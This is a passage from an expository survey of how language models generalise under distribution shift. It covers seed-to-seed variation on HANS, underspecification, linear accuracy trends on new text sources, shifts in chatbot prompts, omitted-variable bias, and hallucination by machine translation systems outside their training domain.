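Later work has also found a wide spread between training runs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports three ordinary BERT runs that averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. A training method designed to remove shortcuts raised the average to 55.5% and the standard deviation to 18.5 points. A developer who used the method would probably get a better model, but would not know how much better it was.

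### Why the standard score cannot separate the copies

Suppose that two models, f and g, take the same test of n items. On any item where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Only the items on which they disagree can matter:

$$\bigl|\text{acc}(f)-\text{acc}(g)\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : f(x_i)\neq g(x_i)\,\}\bigr|$$

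In words, the scores can differ by no more than the share of items on which the models disagree.

Suppose a test has 10,000 items and two possible labels. One model has learned the correct rule, and another has learned a shortcut that gives a different answer on only 100 items. Those 100 items can change the difference between their scores by at most one percentage point. If both models get 8,316 of the other 9,900 items right, the model with the correct rule scores 84.16% and the model with the shortcut scores 83.16%. On a test made up only of items like those 100, the first model would score 100% and the second 0%.

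The relevant items are even rarer in MNLI, where 261 training pairs, about 0.07% of the total, contradict the lexical overlap shortcut. If such pairs are equally rare in the standard test set, it contains about seven, and a model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a real case with the same extremes. Small models learned to classify sequences of brackets, and could do so using either of two rules. One rule requires the brackets to be properly nested, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The unfamiliar test used sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each but are not properly nested. A model that had learned the nesting rule scored 100% on this test, and a model that had learned the counting rule scored 0%.

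Two models' scores can differ by no more than the share of items on which they disagree, but models with similar scores may still disagree often. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical copies that both score 60% and give the same answer on only 20% of the items. On average, any two of BERT's copies agreed on 93.1% of the standard test, so a typical pair's scores could have differed by up to 6.9 points. The largest actual difference was 1.2 points, because each copy was right on some of the items that the other got wrong, and most disagreements cancelled out.

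### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same average loss on held-out data from the training distribution p. The losses of these models under another distribution q may be far apart. The procedure selects only for low loss under p, so which of the models a developer gets is arbitrary.

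They contrast this with failures that training makes almost inevitable. One skin-lesion image classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model for those images had to use them, and every well-trained copy would share the defect.

Underspecification also differs from a uniform loss of accuracy. If 100 copies all fell from 84% to 60% on a new kind of text, a developer could test one and know what to expect from the rest. With underspecification, accuracy varies between copies, so testing one is little help in predicting how another will do. Both patterns appear in BERT's results on HANS, where its failure on passives was nearly uniform across runs but its accuracy on subject-object swaps depended heavily on the run.

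McCoy and colleagues had reused a single pretrained BERT and guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the fine-tuned models vary even more. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times on MNLI. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their HANS scores varied far more and depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

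The researchers also ranked the models by MNLI score and by HANS score. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would have helped little, if at all, in finding one that did well on HANS. The MNLI score predicted performance better on some other kinds of altered text, such as MNLI pairs with spelling errors, where the correlation was about 0.4.

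Experiments on social stereotypes gave similar results. In one, 100 models rated the similarity of sentence pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking". The researchers measured the correlation between each model's ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models did about equally well on the ordinary similarity test. Models could therefore score well without strongly associating gender with occupation, and whether a model learned a strong association depended partly on its seeds.

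### What nobody could predict

These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that failures on unfamiliar text are unpredictable, though only for individual copies of a model. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used counts from the training data to predict that models trained on MNLI would do badly on HANS. They could not have predicted how well a particular copy would handle subject-object swaps from its MNLI score, or from its design, training data or pretrained parameters, which all 100 copies shared.

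A developer can find out by running a few hundred such pairs through the finished model. The test takes little compute, but the developer has to think of the construction first and repeat the test after every retraining. If a company retrains its product and gets the same benchmark score, the new version may still fail on different sentences than the old one did.

The 100-run study does not report whether the copies were less confident on the pairs they got wrong. In the original HANS experiments, the models almost always gave one of the three labels a probability above one half. They were therefore rarely split evenly between labels, but they could still have been uncertain.

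### Larger pretrained models do better on HANS

BERT's results do not hold for every model. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) fine-tuned models of several sizes on MNLI, using two training programs. It reports accuracy over all of HANS, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
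| BERT-medium | 42 | 80 | 51–52 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84 | 54–69 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86–87 | 72–78 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90 | 80–82 |

The ranges show the averages from the two programs. Larger models clearly did better, but only above a certain size, since the four smallest versions of BERT all stayed near 50%. Size was not the only factor, since ALBERT-base reached 67 to 69% with 11 million parameters, which it reuses across several layers. Longer fine-tuning also helped.

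RoBERTa-large still made many mistakes. Its overall score was 82%, so if it got all the entailed pairs right, it got only 64% of the others right. The results for BERT-base are an example of underspecification, because switching from one training program to the other raised the model's HANS accuracy from 54% to 69% but left its MNLI accuracy at 84%.

These results weaken the case for expecting any particular HANS failure in a larger model, but they are less informative about how much copies of a model vary. RoBERTa-large's HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of one point or less, but that comes from three runs per program, and an overall average can hide large differences between runs on single constructions. The models that D'Amour and colleagues found to vary were already the larger size of BERT.

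### Two clusters of outcomes

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a larger model can even make the outcome of a run more extreme. The researchers trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but the test used sentences for which the two rules give different questions.

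The researchers trained 80 copies of each model. With three layers, most copies scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models had learned a definite rule, but not always the right one, so hardly any individual model matches their average score.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models. Training such models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers randomised the last part of the network and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two clusters. One cluster scored near 0% on a multiple-choice benchmark because its models did not give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When questions made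 up more than 20% of the mixture, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. All the copies of a model three times larger did too, even with 10% questions.

In this case, more data and a larger model made the outcome more reliable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) also found that runs varied most near the limit of what a small model could learn. On a hard version of a number puzzle, runs took anywhere from 2,000 to 20,000 training steps to learn the rule, while on an easier version they learned it at nearly the same time.

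Zhao and colleagues also checked the copies' training loss, which developers usually watch. The losses formed a single smooth peak rather than two clusters, so a developer could not have used them to tell which copies had succeeded.

### Stability on ordinary benchmarks

The best evidence for stability comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which studied 50 pretraining runs of Pythia, an open family of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice benchmarks was similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size and both with sudden jumps in loss during training.

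The individual answers were less stable. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) gave the 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models from this collection a less familiar task. They taught each model separate facts about invented people, such as which city a person lived in and which country the city was in. They then asked questions that required combining the two facts, using only people whose facts had never been combined in training. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. The two faulty runs might account for some of the spread among the larger models, but van der Wal and colleagues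 found no faulty runs at the smaller size.

The main experiment in the same paper used 278 very small models trained on statements about the positions of cities. Their pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning on a new geometry task, they scored between 7% and 50% on combinations of cities that fine-tuning had not covered. Fifteen scored 30% or more, and only two of these were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss.

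Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. When they trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representation, both improved to nearly 30%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. They could not identify what makes a representation good, so they had no reliable way to pick the best models before fine-tuning. No one knows whether the same variation exists in much larger models.

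Standard test scores can also vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a recent open model to reason in Greek, once with each of three random seeds. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning benchmark. All three reasoned in Greek, but the lowest-scoring model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its replies, against 10% and 3% for the others. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method that the researchers were trying to explain. They calculated that confirming even the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each method, more than they could run.

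## Accuracy on new sources of ordinary text

Researchers wrote the HANS pairs and the CheckList templates to expose particular weaknesses. Most text that people give a model was not written for that purpose and differs from the training data only because it comes from another website, region or year. Models usually lose accuracy on this text too, but the average loss is much more regular than the HANS scores, and researchers can often predict it.

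### New test sets for SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) consists of Wikipedia passages and questions about them, and every answer is a stretch of words from the passage. By 2020 the best models scored about as well as people on it. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets to test these models on other text.

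One set used Wikipedia articles that were not in the original data. The others used New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers matched the passages to SQuAD's in length. They hired crowd workers to write and answer the questions, and kept the original instructions, interface and rate of pay. Each set has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions. The researchers then tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on these sets.

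They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "New York City" and a model answers "New York", all of the model's words are correct (a precision of 1), but it gives only two of the three correct words (a recall of 2/3). F1 is the harmonic mean of these two numbers, here 0.8. The table shows how far average scores fell below those on the original test.

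| Source of the passages | Fall for models (F1 points) | Fall for people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, new articles | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set serves as a control because its text comes from the same source as SQuAD's. The 1.5-point drop there reflects everything else that changed when the researchers rebuilt the test, so the much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon must come mostly from the change of source.

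The people tested were graduate students and postdocs who co-wrote the paper. They practised on 500 questions, then answered about 1,000 from each set. Their scores show what careful, motivated readers can do, rather than average ones. Their scores fell about as much on new Wikipedia articles as on Amazon reviews, so the change of source seems to have had almost no effect on their accuracy.

Miller and colleagues could not determine why Reddit and Amazon were hard for the models. The mix of answer types (names, numbers and so on) differed slightly between sources, but this difference predicted a fall of only 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where the actual fall was 14. Differences in sentence structure predicted a fall of 1.9 points, and differences in the reasoning required predicted almost none. Removing malformed questions from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1.

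### The effect of pretraining

The models on the leaderboard ranged from older designs to pretrained ones such as BERT. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the two groups in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. Using seven datasets, they trained each model on one source and tested it on another. The table gives some of their results for two pretrained models and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The rows on captions and news show the correlation between a model's similarity ratings and people's, multiplied by 100. The other rows show percentage accuracy.

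| Training source and new source | LSTM | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews by the public, then short ones by critics | 89.9 → 63.7 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Reviews of American restaurants, then of Japanese ones | 88.0 → 89.6 | 91.0 → 92.2 | 93.0 → 93.4 |
| Image captions, then video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| News headlines, then sentences from news articles | 66.2 → −1.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

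Pretraining helped a great deal where the older models did badly, but some changes of source still lowered scores. RoBERTa's score dropped by almost 16 points between the two kinds of news text, though it did not drop between the two kinds of caption.

In the same paper, the smaller BERT, fine-tuned on the telephone conversations in MNLI, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters. McCoy and colleagues had found that BERT got almost every non-entailed passive wrong on HANS, which tests the same task. A model can therefore keep its average accuracy on a new genre and still have a serious fault.

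Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. RoBERTa did lose less, and they suspected this was because its pretraining data was larger and more varied. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the older models used word representations computed from about 840 billion words and word pieces, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. Pretrained models may also lose their advantage over older ones when the data is noisy. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust than the older ones when part of the data was noisy.

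Some of these tests, such as the restaurant reviews, were too easy to reveal much. In 2023 Yuan, Chen and colleagues introduced a harder benchmark, BOSS. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists its five tasks: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic comments, natural language inference, finding names in text, and answering questions about a passage. Each task has one large training source and three new sources. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), Yuan and colleagues measured how similar the available datasets were in meaning and paired the least similar ones. This makes BOSS a demanding test but a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose from a typical change of source. One sentiment dataset also contains examples that people wrote to mislead models, so not all of the text in BOSS is natural.

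*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that in BOSS, performance on the training source still correlated positively with performance on new sources. Other researchers have studied this relationship in much more detail.

### Accuracy on the line

We can plot each model as a point, with its score on the old source on the horizontal axis and its score on the new source on the vertical axis. If the source made no difference, the points would lie on the diagonal. In practice they usually lie below it, often close to a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found this pattern in several image-recognition tasks. Changing a model's design, size, length of training or number of training examples mostly moved its point along the line.

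The fit is best if both scores first go through the probit function, Φ⁻¹:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})\approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})+c$$

Here a_old and a_new are a model's scores on the two sources, written as fractions, and m and c are the slope and intercept of the line. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The transformation stretches the top of the scale, where a gain of one point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

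The 2020 SQuAD study reports a slope of 0.95 for Amazon reviews but no intercept, which can be estimated from any model close to the line. BERT-large scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon. The probits of these scores are 1.454 and 0.871, so the intercept is about 0.871 − 0.95 × 1.454 = −0.511. An older model, BiDAF with ELMo, scored 85.9 on SQuAD, which has a probit of 1.076. Its forecast for Amazon is 0.95 × 1.076 − 0.511 = 0.511, which converts back to a score of 69.5, close to the actual 69.2. Subtracting BERT-large's loss of 11.9 points would have given 74.0.

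The same calculation for four more models gives the following.

| Model | SQuAD score | Forecast for Amazon | Actual score on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 65.1 | 64.1 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 57.8 | 56.2 |

The slope came from a fit that included these models, so the forecasts are not fully independent. They still show a tight pattern, though with exceptions. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score but fell almost four points short of its forecast, while a variant of XLNet scored above its forecast. On New York Times articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points, and the share of its answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell by about 40 points. Someone who chose a model for news articles by its leaderboard rank would have chosen badly.

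### Why the line appears and where it breaks

The 2021 paper offers a simple mathematical case in which a line must appear. Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and each text becomes a list of d numbers, x. In the old source, x is scattered around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

$$a_{\text{old}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

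In the new source, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the scatter becomes γσ. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The last term depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with the random direction. When d is large, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the term nearly vanishes and all classifiers fall on a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, for example, a model that scores 95% on the old source would score about 87.5% on the new one.

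This result explains how very different models can share a line, but it does not fully describe real text, because its line has no intercept and the line for Amazon reviews has one of about −0.5. Other scales may also fit as well as the probit scale. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted two straight segments to one set of results on the ordinary scale and got an almost identical fit.

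The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to anything the classifier has learned, so we might expect exceptions when a model relies on a shortcut that the new source removes. A model that uses the shortcut more than another might score higher on the old source and lower on the new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which models with higher scores on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found no such reversal across its tasks, but scores on old and new data followed a straight line on only some of them. On others, all the models did very badly on new data, whatever they had scored on the old.

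Images of breast tissue are a clear exception. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours and tested them on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate on slides from the new one. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

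Question answering has milder exceptions. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. On most of these datasets, models that scored higher on SQuAD also clearly tended to score higher. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, gains on SQuAD brought smaller gains than elsewhere. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly only once they scored above about 70 on SQuAD.

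Fitting a line also requires labeling a sample from the new source and scoring several models on it. A developer who has that sample could simply test the model in question, so the line is most useful for estimating how much more accurate a better model would be. Methods that forecast accuracy without labels are less dependable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of them on 29 datasets and found that they worked for some shifts, such as artificial corruption, but not for all the complex shifts that occur in practice.

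### Predictable averages and unpredictable errors

A forecast for a new source is a forecast of an average over thousands of questions, and chance variation largely cancels out in an average. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score over n questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.7, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy is about half a percentage point for 10,000 questions and 46 points for a single question. A developer could be nearly certain that the model will get about 3,000 of the 10,000 questions wrong without knowing whether its next answer will be wrong.

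Real errors cluster around particular constructions or topics rather than occurring independently, and an average can hide this too. Like the 100 copies of BERT, two models can have nearly the same average accuracy, and so both appear to fall on the line, yet differ greatly on a rare construction. A user whose questions mostly contain that construction would find one model far more useful than the other.

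Awadalla and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large with different random seeds and found that its average robustness to new sources barely changed. The copies could still differ greatly on rare constructions.

### Prompts from new months, users and places

Few people now fine-tune a model to pick answers out of Wikipedia passages. A more current concern is whether a chat model trained on conversations with one group of users still works well for another. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this with a method called LENS, using WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between the public and OpenAI's models.

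They took 479,000 English prompts and their replies from April 2023 to May 2024 and divided them by date, by type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by location, such as California, Paris or Tokyo. This gave 192 settings, each with one group for training and a different group for testing. They fine-tuned three base models, Llama3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, on each of 27 sets of training prompts, producing 81 models.

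For each setting, the researchers also fine-tuned a comparison model on prompts from the target group. For example, a model trained on prompts from users in Tokyo and one trained on prompts from users in California would both answer 100 new prompts from California. When testing across time, they trained the comparison model on all prompts up to and including the target month, while the other model's data stopped earlier. GPT-4o compared each pair of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie.

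The table shows the results for the model that had not trained on the target group. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 out of 1 when compared with each other.

| What changed | Lost (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 | 0.54 |
| Type of user | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 0.61 |
| Location | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.05 |

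The paper's summary describes these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the three figures in the "Lost" column, so it is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model could lose 73% of the time and still give an acceptable answer to every prompt, if the answers it was compared with were usually a little better. The study did not measure how many answers were wrong.

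Time had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the model with older data lost about 54% of its comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if both models were equally good. It tended to lose more often as the gap in time grew. Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of prompts themselves and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more instructions about format.

The effects for users and locations are large but harder to interpret. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different dates, yet the loss rate was twice as high. Prompts from different locations were far less alike than either, yet the loss rate was almost the same as for types of user. Something besides the difference between the prompts may therefore affect the loss rate. WildChat's replies came from several OpenAI models, so one group's training data might have contained better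 replies. A useful check would be to fine-tune two models on random halves of the same group and confirm that they win equally often. The researchers made this kind of comparison for MAUVE and their other measures of text, but they do not report one for the win rates, nor do they report swapping the order in which GPT-4o saw the two answers.

### Whether broad pretraining makes most text familiar

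One could argue that this matters less each year, because a model pretrained on much of the public internet has probably been trained on many Reddit posts, product reviews and newspaper articles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a broad mixture of training data can make many new domains "less exotic". Pretraining data may also contain information about the specific shift a model will face, which in the mathematical case above would raise the model above the line.

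The best support for this view in question answering comes from Awadalla and colleagues. They tested some models with no SQuAD training, or with only a few worked examples in the prompt. These models did better on new sources than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well elsewhere, so the gain from fine-tuning was mostly limited to SQuAD's Wikipedia passages. When the researchers increased the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, the models improved on SQuAD but their advantage on new sources shrank.

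It is hard to tell how much of that advantage comes from general ability and how much from having seen the test material. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by using artificial languages with exact grammars. Its models learned one language, either by fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt, and were then tested on five others that differed from it by increasing amounts. The two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the most similar language.

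Recent models can also be sensitive to small changes in familiar material. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma4 and GPT-OSS, on school mathematics problems. They changed the numbers in each problem but not the steps needed to solve it. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two sets of simpler problems. The researchers altered only problems that a model had first answered correctly, which probably exaggerates the fall, since some of those first answers would have been lucky. The study also used an artificial change and only open models, so its results do not show how accurate the strongest commercial models are on new sources of natural text.

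Even a model trained on every kind of text would face some shifts. People coin slang, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes a term of praise. Events also happen after training ends. The right answer can also change while the text stays the same, because the answer depends on something the user did not write.

The answer to "How old do I have to be to buy alcohol?" is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain. Suppose 90% of the people who ask it in the training data are American and the rest are British, and a model learns to answer 21. It is wrong 10% of the time. If its developer then launches it in Britain and the proportions reverse, it is wrong 90% of the time, even though the question appeared thousands of times in its training data.

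Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, explain why the usual corrections miss such cases. The standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to training texts that are common in the new population. In the example, the wording is equally common in both populations, so every weight is 1 and the estimated error stays at 10%. The omitted variable is the user's country. When a model converts a text into numbers, it can also lose a detail that a human reader would notice.

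Their remedy is to add an allowance for what might be missing:

$$L_{\text{worst}}=L_{\text{adjusted}}+\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

L_adjusted is the estimated loss after the usual correction. σ measures the variation in loss that the model's representation of the text does not explain, and ν measures the size of the weights. C_Y reflects how much the omitted facts would help predict the loss, C_D reflects how much they would help tell the two populations apart, and ρ reflects how closely these two effects are correlated. An omitted fact therefore biases the estimate only if it affects the loss and also differs in frequency between the populations.

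In the alcohol example, σ is 0.3, and ν, C_Y and ρ are all 1. C_D is about 2.67, because British users are nine times as common in the new population and American users are one-ninth as common. The worst-case error is 0.1 + 1 × 1 × 2.67 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.9, which equals the actual error.

We could do that calculation only because we knew which fact was missing. In practice nobody can compute ρ, C_Y and C_D from the data, since they describe information the data does not contain. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with observable facts, or working backwards from a few labelled examples from the new population. They report that training a model to minimise the worst-case loss improved its results on new data compared with the standard correction. A simpler remedy for a chatbot is sometimes to ask the user which country they are in before answering.

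## Machine translation that invents fluent text outside its domain

A translation system generates every word itself, unlike a model trained on SQuAD, which can only pick words out of the passage it is given, so that even its wrong answers come from the text. When a translation system trained on one field gets text from another, it sometimes produces a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning fluent output that the input or the facts do not support.

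*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) gives an example from a German–English system trained on medical text. Given the input "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"), the system produced "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a reference to section 5.2. Someone who reads no German could not tell from this sentence alone that the translation was wrong.

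### A medical translator tested on other fields

Müller and colleagues trained their system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested it on five kinds of text. For comparison, they also trained a statistical system, an older design that assembles a translation from stored phrases. The table gives BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The last column is for a neural system trained on all five kinds of text.

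| Test text | Words not in the medical training data (%) | Statistical, medical training | Neural, medical training | Neural, all five fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.4 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 9.4 | 19.8 | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| Software | 20.1 | 21.4 | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Subtitles | 18.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 18.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 15.9 |

The neural system scored 62.3 on legal text after training on all five fields, so legal text was not hard in itself. Scores on subtitles and the Koran stayed below 20 even then, so distribution shift explains only part of why they were low. Unknown words don't fully explain the low scores either, because software text had the most unknown words, but both medical systems scored much higher on it than on subtitles or the Koran.

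The two medical systems had almost the same average BLEU score outside medicine (11.8 and 11.7), but they failed in different ways. One of the researchers rated 100 sentences from each field without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the meaning of the source. Hallucinations rose from 2% of the neural system's translations on medical text to an average of 35% on the other fields, but only from 1% to 4% for the statistical system. The statistical system also translated badly outside medicine, but its bad translations were usually not fluent. On the Koran, 2% of its translations were fluent, compared with 36% of the neural system's.

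A single rater is a weak basis for such figures, but a second study got similar ones. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) used the same data with two raters, both native German speakers. Hallucinations made up 1 to 2% of translations of medical text and 33 to 35% of translations from the other fields. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, but their disagreement could not plausibly account for such a large gap.

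### How the decoder loses the source

A neural translation system has two parts. The encoder turns the source sentence, x, into a set of numbers, and the decoder produces the translation, y, one word at a time. At each step t, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next word from the source and from the words it has already produced, written y_{<t}. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these:

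$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A neural decoder can ignore the source sentence, whereas a statistical system has to account for each part of it. The decoder is essentially an English language model that also receives information about a German sentence. If that sentence is unlike anything in training, the encoder's numbers may be little help, while the preceding English words remain a good guide to what usually comes next. Müller and colleagues gave a medical translation system a sentence meaning that Turkey's production was 1.3% of China's, and its translation ended "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug makers use these cells widely, so "hamster" is a likely word after "Chinese" in medical text.

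Wang and Sennrich argue that the usual training method makes this worse by creating a mismatch called exposure bias. During training, the system predicts each word from the previous words of a correct human translation. In use, it predicts each word from its own previous output, which may already contain errors that it was not trained to recover from.

To look for its effects, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the words of the correct translation with those it gave to the words of a "distractor", a random medical sentence of the same length. When the source came from another field, the correct translation had a clear advantage only for the first few words. After that, the model gave both about the same probability, so it was unlikely to penalise a translation that had begun wrongly. When the source was medical, the correct translation had a much larger advantage at the start.

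A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model can assign a higher probability to a hallucination than to a correct translation. Suppose the correct translation has ten words, each with a probability of 0.3. A hallucinated stock medical sentence has probabilities of 0.1 for each of its first two words and 0.4 for each of the other eight. Multiplied together, these give the correct translation a probability of about 5.9 in a million and the stock sentence about 6.6 in a million.

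$$0.3^{10}\approx 5.9\times10^{-6},\qquad 0.1^{2}\times0.4^{8}\approx 6.6\times10^{-6}$$

The medical sentence is slightly more probable overall, but a system that keeps only the most probable word at each step would miss it because it would reject the first word. Most systems use beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial translations at each step. With a large k, the medical sentence can stay among them until its later words make it the most probable. Wang and Sennrich found this pattern in practice. In one of their systems, the share of hallucinations outside medicine rose from 27% with k = 1 to 33% with k = 4 and 39% with k = 50.

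They then tried a training method that uses the system's own output. In minimum risk training, the system generates several candidate translations ỹ for each source sentence, and training minimises their expected error:

$$\sum_{\tilde{y}}P(\tilde{y}\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y},y)$$

Δ measures how far a candidate is from the human translation y. The method reduced the hallucination rate outside medicine from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. Exposure bias is therefore part of the cause, but most of the hallucinations remained. BLEU on medical text hardly changed (from 58.9 to 58.8 in the second system), so a developer who tested only on medical text would have seen no benefit.

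### Large language models as translators

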